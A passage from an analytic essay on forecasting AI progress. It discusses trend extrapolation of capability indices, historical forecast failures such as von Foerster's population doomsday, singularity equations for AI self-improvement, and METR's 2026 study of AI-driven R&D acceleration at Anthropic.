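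They did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML. They also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in daily values between releases so that a burst of new models would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

Two straight lines gave the best predictions on the first three measures, one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. The break came in 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models. These models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves that bend upwards predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

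WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch suggests this is because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated as much.

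The acceleration of 2024 therefore looks real, at least for programming and mathematics, but the test is less useful for choosing a curve to extend. Nobody could have chosen the pair of lines that did best before 2024, because they depend on separating models by a feature that companies had not yet introduced. The next change of slope may be just as hard to anticipate, and a curve that predicts well over six months may predict badly over six years.

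The change is visible in the ECI without any fitting. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the index rose by about 5 points, or 4 a year. It rose by another 6.6 points in the three months to the release of o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. From there to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by about 29 points, or 15 a year. This last rate is almost four times the first, a larger speedup than Epoch estimates, but each rate depends on just two models, and the GPT-4 value comes from an older edition of the index. Growth was also about 15 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the ECI seems to have followed a fairly straight line since the break.

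The question of a jump or a steeper slope came up again with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), METR's data also fit a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep.

### Uncertainty about the line and about the next point

Forecasters can know a trend quite precisely and still be wrong about the next model, because models don't lie exactly on the line. For a straight line fitted to $n$ models, the standard error of a prediction for a new model at time $t$ is

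$$s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t-\bar t)^2}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

where $s$ is the typical distance of a model from the line, the $t_i$ are the release dates and $\bar t$ is their average. The last two terms come from uncertainty about the line itself. They shrink as more models come out, but the final term grows as the forecast goes further beyond the data. The 1 represents the scatter of single models around the line, which remains however many models there are.

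METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, so seven doublings would take 25 to 37 months. Over the next six months, the same interval allows 1.1 to 1.7 doublings, which is a small difference compared with the noise in a single measurement. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, ran from 1.2 doublings below METR's estimate to 2.5 above it. Measurement noise is therefore the main source of uncertainty in a forecast of the next release, but the doubling time matters more for a forecast several years ahead.

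METR's interval for the doubling time shows how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks. It doesn't account for possible future changes in the doubling time itself, so the uncertainty about a date several years away is larger than 25 to 37 months.

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how hard it is to learn from one new measurement. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes her January 2026 prediction that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent, faster pace continued. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she decided her forecast had been much too conservative.

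That measurement warranted caution. Lee noted that it was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. A comment on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the model's 80% horizon lay close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Still, Cotra's revision looks right so far. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, the record had reached her 80th percentile by September.

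### Von Foerster's doomsday

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, published a forecast in 1960 that fitted its data well and still failed. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the hyperbola

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $t$ is the year. The curve was typically within about 7% of the estimates. It becomes infinite late in 2026, and they named the day as Friday, 13 November. The exact day was mostly a joke, since they gave a margin of error of 5.5 years, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, calls the model surprisingly accurate as a description of population history.

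Von Foerster and his colleagues also justified the hyperbola by arguing that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming natural limits and grow faster. In many other species, crowding slows growth because the animals compete for food, which produces a logistic curve. If the percentage growth rate instead rises in proportion to the population, the result is a hyperbola.

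They also tested how stable the date was. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the same formula and the population figures of his time, could have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110, and Napoleon within 30. This shows only that people fitting the same shape to more data get increasingly similar dates, though it may have made the forecast seem more trustworthy. Epoch's test is stricter because it compares predictions with measurements made later.

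The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since roughly halved, but the total population stayed ahead of the formula for decades. Umpleby's 1987 paper was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, and according to Willms the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the forecast and doomsday. *End of the world in 2026?* places the visible break around 2000. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for that year, when there were about 6.1 billion, and 27 billion for 2020, when there were about 7.8 billion. On doomsday, 13 November 2026, the population was a little over 8 billion.

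The growth rate fell behind the formula much earlier than the total did. The formula requires growth of 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% in 1980 and 3% in 1994. By 1980, the world's population needed to be growing as fast as it had at its peak, but it was growing more slowly. The total stayed ahead for so long because growth before and around 1968 had been faster than the formula required. Someone forecasting AI could miss a similar slowdown by checking only whether the latest model is above the trend line, and not whether doubling times still match the prediction.

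*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the model's lack of a resource limit. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, emphasises the loop between population and technology, which weakened when population growth slowed in the 1960s. Alexander's account fits better, because growth slowed mainly through falling birth rates, not food shortages. People had more resources than ever but did not use them to have more children, so the mechanism behind the hyperbola stopped working. Population data from before 1958 could not have revealed that this would happen.

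The margin of 5.5 years covered uncertainty about the numbers in the formula, but not about whether the formula was right. Even if growth was hyperbolic, the margin may have been too narrow. *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a hyperbola with an exponent of 1.17 and a singularity around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well.

### Waves that level off

Some researchers expect AI to follow S-curves instead. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, model its history as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of technology:

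$$y(t) = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{a_i}{1+e^{-(t-m_i)/w_i}}$$

Each wave has its own size $a_i$, midpoint $m_i$ and width $w_i$. Jin and colleagues fit this curve to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems between 1950 and 2023 and find three waves. The first adds about 15 systems, with a midpoint in 1957; the second adds about 63, with a midpoint around 1993; and the third, deep learning, adds about 1,665, with a midpoint around 2024. In this model, AI development was fastest in about 2024 and will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough. A separate fit to the number of AI research papers gives similar dates. They conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

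That conclusion does not follow from counts of systems and papers, which don't measure what the systems can do. Companies could release fewer notable systems each year while making larger improvements with each one. The ECI also shows no slowdown after 2024, when the third wave was supposed to be at its fastest.

The forecast is uncertain even as a forecast of counts, because the data end in 2023, before the estimated midpoint of the third wave. Roughly half of that wave is therefore extrapolation, and its ceiling depends on a slight bend in the first half. Jin and colleagues reject exponential growth because an exponential fits much worse, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation a curve accounts for) of 0.945 against 0.9996 for the waves. But they also tried a log-periodic power law, a curve used to model financial bubbles that breaks down at a finite critical date, and its $R^2$ was 0.9995.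 The two were practically tied on a measure that penalises extra parameters (168.9 for the power law and 168.6 for the waves, where lower is better). The waves had a smaller average percentage error (3.4% against 15.4%), but that measure gives a lot of weight to the early decades, when there were so few systems that missing by two or three was a large percentage. For the recent years, which matter most to the forecast, a curve that levels off and a curve that breaks down at a critical date fit about equally well.

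The paper's 95% bands also make the forecast look more certain than it is. Their formula omits the 1 that a prediction interval has under the square root, so they cover uncertainty about the fitted curve but not the scatter of future points around it. They also leave out uncertainty about the number of waves, which the paper assumes is exactly three.

The idea of successive waves is more convincing than the dates. Epoch's separate lines for reasoning models and other models look rather like one wave overtaking another. A series of S-curves, each larger than the last, can also resemble exponential growth for decades. Jin and colleagues expect a fourth wave to begin quietly as the third runs out, but their formula can't predict when it will start, because the researcher chooses the number of waves before fitting the curve.

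## When AI speeds up its own development

Until recently, people did almost all of the research behind each new AI model. If AI systems take over a large part of that research, better systems will produce the next improvements sooner, and a curve fitted to earlier years will underestimate progress. Premise 4 allows for this change in the trend as long as forecasters can model it. They usually use one equation, which can predict a singularity within three years or none at all, depending on the value of a single exponent.

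### How the exponent sets the date

Let $A$ be the capability of the best AI system on some scale. The standard equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises, $k$ is a constant, and $r$ determines how much that speed depends on current capability. If $r$ is 0, capability rises at the same speed however good the systems become. If $r$ is 1, systems that are twice as capable improve twice as fast, which produces exponential growth.

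Dividing both sides by $A$ gives the relative growth rate, $g = kA^{r-1}$. When $r$ is above 1, this rate rises with capability, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. To find how long infinitely many doublings would take, we add up the time needed for each small gain, from today's level $A_0$ to infinity:

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{kA^r} = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,kA_0^{\,r-1}} = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,g}$$

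Here $g$ is today's relative growth rate. The table uses $g = 0.7$ a year, at which capability currently doubles about once a year.

| Exponent $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Years to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% shorter | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 2.9 |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 14.3 |
| 1.01 | 0.7% shorter | 143 |
| 1 | the same length | never |
| 0.9 | 7% longer | never |

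A small error in $r$ matters little near 2 and enormously near 1. (The time-horizon curve whose doublings each took 10% less time than the last has an $r$ of about 1.15.)

Researchers usually build $r$ out of other quantities. Ord traces the common approach to an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

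$L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their productivity. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. $\beta$ is positive because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, this equation gives slower than exponential growth.

The equation behaves differently if the researchers are AI systems. Let $C$ be the computing power available for research and $A$ the research labour that AI produces per unit of computing power, so that $L = CA$. If $C$ stays constant, the equation becomes $dA/dt = kA^r$ with $r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. There is a singularity only if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, meaning that the extra labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the research. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$, $r$ is 1.2 and the singularity is 7 years away at today's $g$ of 0.7. If we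 swap the two values, $r$ is 0.8 and there is no singularity.

In this version, the efficiency of AI explodes, and therefore so does the amount of labour it can supply, even if its intelligence doesn't change. Ord regards the model as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### A singularity in 2032

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* measures AI by processor performance, $A$, and splits the future into two periods. In the first, human engineers improve the machines. Because the engineers' intelligence, $I$, is constant, performance grows exponentially, doubling every 18 months ($g \approx 0.46$ per year). When the machines reach human level, they take over the engineering, so $A$ replaces $I$ in the growth equation, giving $dA/dt = kA^2$.

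If human-level performance is 100 times that of the machines of 2020, the first period lasts about 10 years. For $r = 2$, the formula above gives a second period of $1/g$, or 2.2 years. The singularity then comes in about 2032.

The paper is right to present this as an illustration, because the date depends on an uncertain estimate of the brain's performance. The estimates it quotes range from $3 \times 10^{13}$ to $10^{25}$ operations per second, and every factor of ten moves the date by 5 years. The highest estimate puts the singularity in about 2062, and the lowest puts it in about 2005, since the largest computers passed that level long before 2020.

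The choice of exponent matters as much. If $r$ in the second period were 1.1 and the growth rate did not jump at the handover, that period would last 22 years instead of 2.2. According to the paper, past growth can't show which exponent is right. As long as people do all the engineering, $I$ is constant, so any relationship between the engineer's intelligence and the speed of progress fits the data equally well. The paper suggests that forecasters watch for growth that becomes faster than exponential before machines reach human level, as a possible sign of a coming singularity.

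### Faster than exponential, but always finite

Ord shows that this sign is weaker than it seems. In the equation with $A^r$, any growth that is faster than exponential in the long run leads to a singularity, but that is a peculiarity of using a power of $A$. He replaces $kA^r$ with a general function $f(A)$. The time it takes to reach infinity is then

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

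and there is a singularity only if this integral is finite and $f$ stays positive all the way up.

If $f(A) = A \ln A$, the relative growth rate is $\ln A$, which rises without limit, so capability grows faster than any exponential. But the integral of $1/(A \ln A)$ is $\ln(\ln A)$, which also rises without limit, though extremely slowly. Capability therefore grows as an exponential of an exponential and is still finite at every date. The 2020 model gives the same result when the speed of progress depends on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence.

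Such an equation could describe a realistic situation. Ord gives the example of $A$ AI researchers who learn a little from each other, so that each contributes in proportion to $\log A$. Kurzweil thought this kind of growth more plausible than growth with a singularity.

Growth of this kind can still be extremely fast. Ord considers a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, where $t$ is in months. It never becomes infinite, but by this formula it is about three trillion times its starting value after two years.

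### The time one round takes

Continuous equations also leave out the generation time, which is how long one round of AI improving AI takes. According to Ord, this ranges from seconds for a system that redesigns the software around it, to months for better training methods, to decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology.

If every round of self-improvement takes the same time, there can be no singularity, however large the gains, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose that rounds take a year each and multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Capability rises by a factor of 32,768 in four years and remains finite after any number of further years, even though the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6, 3 and 1.5, as if a singularity were approaching.

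A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shorten quickly enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, continuing in that pattern, take two years in total. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year shorten too slowly, and their total length grows without limit. If the total is finite, the gain in capability can even shrink from round to round, as long as capability still grows without limit.

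Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described in 1985 how AI could speed up its own development. In his scenario, AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, computers become infinitely fast at the end of the fourth year.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 46.5 months, but each later one takes a month. At the end of the fourth year, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. A year later, they are about 262,000 times as fast. A lower limit on the generation time therefore rules out a mathematical singularity but still allows much of what people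 fear or hope for from an intelligence explosion.

Ord finds it plausible that AI would pass through several phases. Capability would grow exponentially while people do the research, then faster than exponentially while AI shortens the generation time. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate, until capability approaches a ceiling. Measuring a speed-up during the second phase doesn't show how much further the generation time can fall. Ord suggests requiring frontier AI companies to report their generation times.

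### Which results depend on the scale

Whether growth is faster than exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. The quantity $e^{0.05t^2}$ grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm, $0.05t^2$, grows only quadratically. The ECI behaves roughly like a logarithm of the length of tasks that models can complete, so a modest upward bend in the ECI can correspond to faster-than-exponential growth in task length.

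For measures that go to infinity together, the existence and date of a singularity don't depend on the scale. Measuring $A^2$ instead of $A$, for example, halves $r - 1$ and doubles $g$, so $1/((r-1)g)$ stays the same. The need for generation times to approach zero doesn't depend on the scale either, since generation times are measured in ordinary time.

But nobody can observe $f(A)$ to infinity. Ord points out that fast growth over one range can make up for slow growth over another, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless forecasters assume a particular form for $f$. He would still count a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. But measurements of AI are rough, and when the exponent is close to 1, tiny differences in it have huge effects.

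### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most direct so far of whether AI is already speeding up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

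The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was more cautious in its overall judgement. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

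Outsiders could not have made the same estimate, because it relies partly on models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

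Those dates also hint at the generation time, since the training runs finished roughly one to two months apart. But a full round of improvement takes longer than that if the runs overlapped, or if the July model did little to help build the next one.

METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, but called this figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in the speed of progress, so without that contribution progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely contributes entirely on its own.

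The 80% is hard to check because, according to METR, Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the missing parts include METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR also reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw everything were unsure what it meant.

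The estimated speed-up also depends on analysts' choices. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR considered whether Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or whether its models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Epoch's public index fits the lower figure better, having risen steadily by about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra. If we use the score of 174 reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 as the endpoint, the rate since GPT-5 becomes about 19 points a year, or 1.3 times the earlier rate. The comparison is crude because it spans editions of the index, but it suggests the acceleration is recent or largely confined to Anthropic.

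Infobae reports two further caveats from METR. The AECI covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and models may improve faster on these than on other tasks. Progress during the baseline period may also have been unusually slow. If it was 20% slower than normal, a 1.9-fold speed-up becomes 1.5-fold.

A ratio between two slopes also requires an interval scale, on which every point stands for the same amount of capability, as Lewis's objection to the ECI would suggest. If a point gained after October 2025 stood for half as much capability as a point gained before, the speed-up would disappear. There is no particular reason to think the scale is that distorted, but METR's statistical interval doesn't account for the possibility.

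### A jump or a steeper slope

The same scores can also reflect a one-off improvement. dprkay reads METR's data as a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one, which makes the continuing acceleration much smaller. thezvi concedes that, based on public models alone, people could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and the pace had otherwise not changed, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

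They do make it harder to believe that the slope hasn't changed at all. But the three models finished training within about four months of each other, which is a short time for measuring a slope. To see what depends on the slope, suppose that Anthropic's index used to rise by 10 points a year and rose by 19 in the year to October 2026.

| Explanation | Year to October 2026 | Next year | Year after that |
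|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 9, then the old slope | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Jump of 2.7, then a slope 1.63 times as steep | 19 | 16 | 16 |
| Steeper slope without a jump | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Pace multiplies by 1.9 every year | 19 | 36 | 69 |

All four explanations give the same result for the past year, but their predicted gains over the next two years range from 20 to 105 points. Only the fourth involves feedback that keeps strengthening. The second and third are compatible with AI helping researchers by a fixed amount, which would make progress faster without further acceleration.

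### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's public estimates are lower than METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. A confidential version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. According to thezvi, the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5.

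These estimates are roughly consistent. All of them lie within METR's interval, and the difference between 1.9 and 2.1 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either. The exact number matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the dangers of its models, includes a threshold based on a factor of 2. Cotra summarises the threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while Anthropic has told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

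The word "sustained" leaves room for disagreement. A doubling measured over one year, with a possible jump in the middle, might not last. The policy also compares the present with the fastest earlier period, whereas METR compared it with a 19-month average, which can't be higher than the fastest period.

METR nevertheless concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

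Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies speed up too. This defence is reasonable, but the redactions mean outsiders must trust either METR or Anthropic about what is driving the speed-up. Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis.

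### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

To double overall progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains that capability depends on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. In her account, AI has sped up only algorithmic progress. If each used to contribute half of all progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast to double the total, because half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2.

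Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so with the same experimental resources, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Tripling the pace of progress then requires researchers to work nine times as fast. She raises this estimate to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

This figure is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual productivity isn't the same as company-wide progress. Cotra's number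 also depends heavily on its starting point. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as METR found with all developers' models, researchers would need to work about three times as fast by the same arithmetic, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

In July, Kwa (2026) made another estimate from Anthropic's report that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. In the discussion of Kwa's note, one reader supposed that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and that each had taken half the time. Even if coding took no time, people could then produce at most twice as much useful code. An eightfold increase suggests that they have changed how they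 work, perhaps by trying many more ideas in code, or that much of the extra code is less useful.

The feedback can sustain itself only if AI's contribution keeps growing fast enough to overcome these limits. By Cotra's arithmetic, progress at four times the old pace would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast and researchers to work 49 times as fast, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Rapid growth in AI assistance could achieve this. The figures in the staff polls doubled within months, and METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power over the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident about that, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. If people must still choose which experiments to run, their judgement could also limit how much AI assistance speeds up the whole process.

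### Turning the speed-up into a date

Since $t^* = 1/((r-1)g)$, the relative growth rate on the way to a singularity of this type is inversely proportional to the time left. If the pace becomes $s$ times as fast over a period $\Delta$, the time left at the end of that period is

$$\frac{\Delta}{s-1}$$

and neither $r$ nor $k$ appears in the answer. The midpoint of METR's baseline period is around the start of January 2025, and the midpoint of the fast period is in mid-April 2026, about 15.5 months later. If we treat the AECI as the logarithm of $A$, its slope is proportional to $g$ and each estimate of the speed-up gives an approximate date.

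| Speed-up | Source of the figure | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | Top of METR's 95% interval | early 2027 |
| 1.9 | METR's estimate | autumn 2027 |
| 1.5 | Bottom of the interval | late 2028 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | mid-2029 |
| 1.1 | Lowest alternative analysis | 2039 |
| 1 | No speed-up | never |

The middle estimate is in line with Cotra's view that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year, and several forecasters moved their dates forward after the study. But the dates in the table are calculated on the assumption that growth is heading for a singularity, and the two rates METR measured aren't enough to test that. A single jump, a permanently steeper slope or a doubly exponential curve would fit them equally well, and none of these produces a singularity.

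Even if a singularity is certain, its forecast date depends on the scale to which the simplest curve is applied. If the AECI itself grows as $1/(t_0-t)$, where $t_0$ is the date of the singularity, a speed-up of 1.9 puts that date in September 2029. That is two years later than if the quantity whose logarithm the AECI represents grows this way. Ord's result that changing the scale doesn't change the date still holds, because it concerns one curve expressed on two scales, whereas these are two different curves with the same speed-up.

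So a measured speed-up can't date a singularity, but it can help forecasters choose what to measure next. If the singularity is due in autumn 2027, Anthropic's index should rise about four times as fast between October 2026 and April 2027 as it did in the baseline period. If the index instead made a jump and then followed a steeper straight line, it should rise only 1.63 times as fast. Six months of scores could therefore distinguish the two cases, if Anthropic or METR publishes them. Even if the index rose four times as fast, growth might be faster than exponential without heading for a singularity. To tell which, forecasters would need to know how long a full round of improvement takes and how much shorter it can get, which Anthropic has not made public.

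## The level that would count as arrival

To forecast when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, someone has to choose $L$, the level that counts as arrival. The other values in the formula for the crossing date come from data, with the doubling time taken from the trend and today's value from the latest test. A mathematical singularity needs no such threshold, because a quantity going to infinity passes every finite level on the way.

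Forecasters mostly define the level that counts as arrival in one of four ways: AI must match people on a set of tests (as in the ten-ability AGI score), complete tasks of a certain length, take over a job such as programming, or make the economy grow at an unusual rate. Older forecasts often used the computing power of a human brain. Test scores and task lengths are easier to chart than job takeovers or economic growth, but it is harder to say which value matters.

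### From a job to a task length

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, defines its main milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. That preference has no trend line to extrapolate, so the group used as a proxy the 80% time horizon it estimated a model would have by then. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of that horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, though nobody had measured the correct value before or after the change.

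The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the longest 80% horizon in April 2026 at 1.5 hours. The table shows how long steady growth from 1.5 hours would take, counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 4 months | Months, doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.8 | 27 | 37 |
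| 1 year | 10.4 | 42 | 57 |
| 3 years | 12.0 | 48 | 66 |

Lowering the level from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, or about 6 months at the faster pace. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which matters about three times as much. His own dates are earlier than those in the table because he expects the doublings to get shorter. Shortening doublings also make the choice of level less important. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, lowering the level to one year moves the date by only 2 months.

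A threefold error in the level is therefore tolerable, but the error could be much larger. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The required horizon also depends on the kind of task and on how reliable the model must be. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 models will have 50% horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It expects their 90% horizons on the same tasks to be closer to hours or days. Models could therefore have already passed a "one year" threshold or still be far from it, depending on the kind of task and the required reliability, which people often don't specify.

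Kokotajlo argues for a fairly short horizon requirement. An Automated Coder may not need to handle every long project at the start, provided that it improves fast enough for its horizon to stay ahead of the tasks it meets. A colleague at the AI Futures Project admits not fully understanding this argument, and guesses that, outside the model's explicit settings, their biggest disagreement about the date is "a pure vibes-level difference".

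The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate, which Kokotajlo estimates at once every 5 months. It sets the threshold for an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. The full version of the group's model implies 32, but using that threshold would delay the forecast date by less than 4 months, and today's uplift affects the date more than the choice of threshold does.

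| Coding uplift today | Basis | Months until it reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower limit, from a METR study | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 |

So the new method has a clearer threshold but a less certain starting point. METR thinks its study understated the uplift, while Kokotajlo's group suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimate theirs. A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which also requires a guess about how much revenue an Automated Coder would bring. All three methods give similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds encouraging. But the same few people chose the settings for each method, and they concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

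### Nordhaus's economic tests

People define transformative AI by its effects, so the most natural threshold for it is a rate of economic growth. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, placed the singularity at the point when the economy starts to grow by more than 20% a year, a rate that would double it in less than four years.

In his model, firms produce goods with labour and with information capital, such as computers and software, which keeps improving. The long-run outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. If $\sigma$ is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and better computers eventually make little difference. If it is above 1, firms rely more and more on information capital, which they can use to produce more information capital, and growth accelerates without limit. *Failed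 Singularity Model* notes that this happens even though the rate of innovation in the model stays constant. The mechanism is therefore different from AI speeding up AI research, and an economy could have either one without the other.

Nordhaus ran a simulation with a fixed labour force, capital that becomes 10% more productive every year, and $\sigma$ of 1.25. Growth exploded after about 70 years, passing 20% a year at roughly the time capital's share of national income passed 80%. He then looked for signs of this pattern in American data.

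| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous | Close to 1 |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative | About 1% a year in 2000–2014, far below its peak in the 1950s |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Positive | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | Capital fell slowly relative to output |
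| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive | Rising, but more than a century from 80% |
| Hidden productivity gains in other industries | Negative | No broad acceleration |

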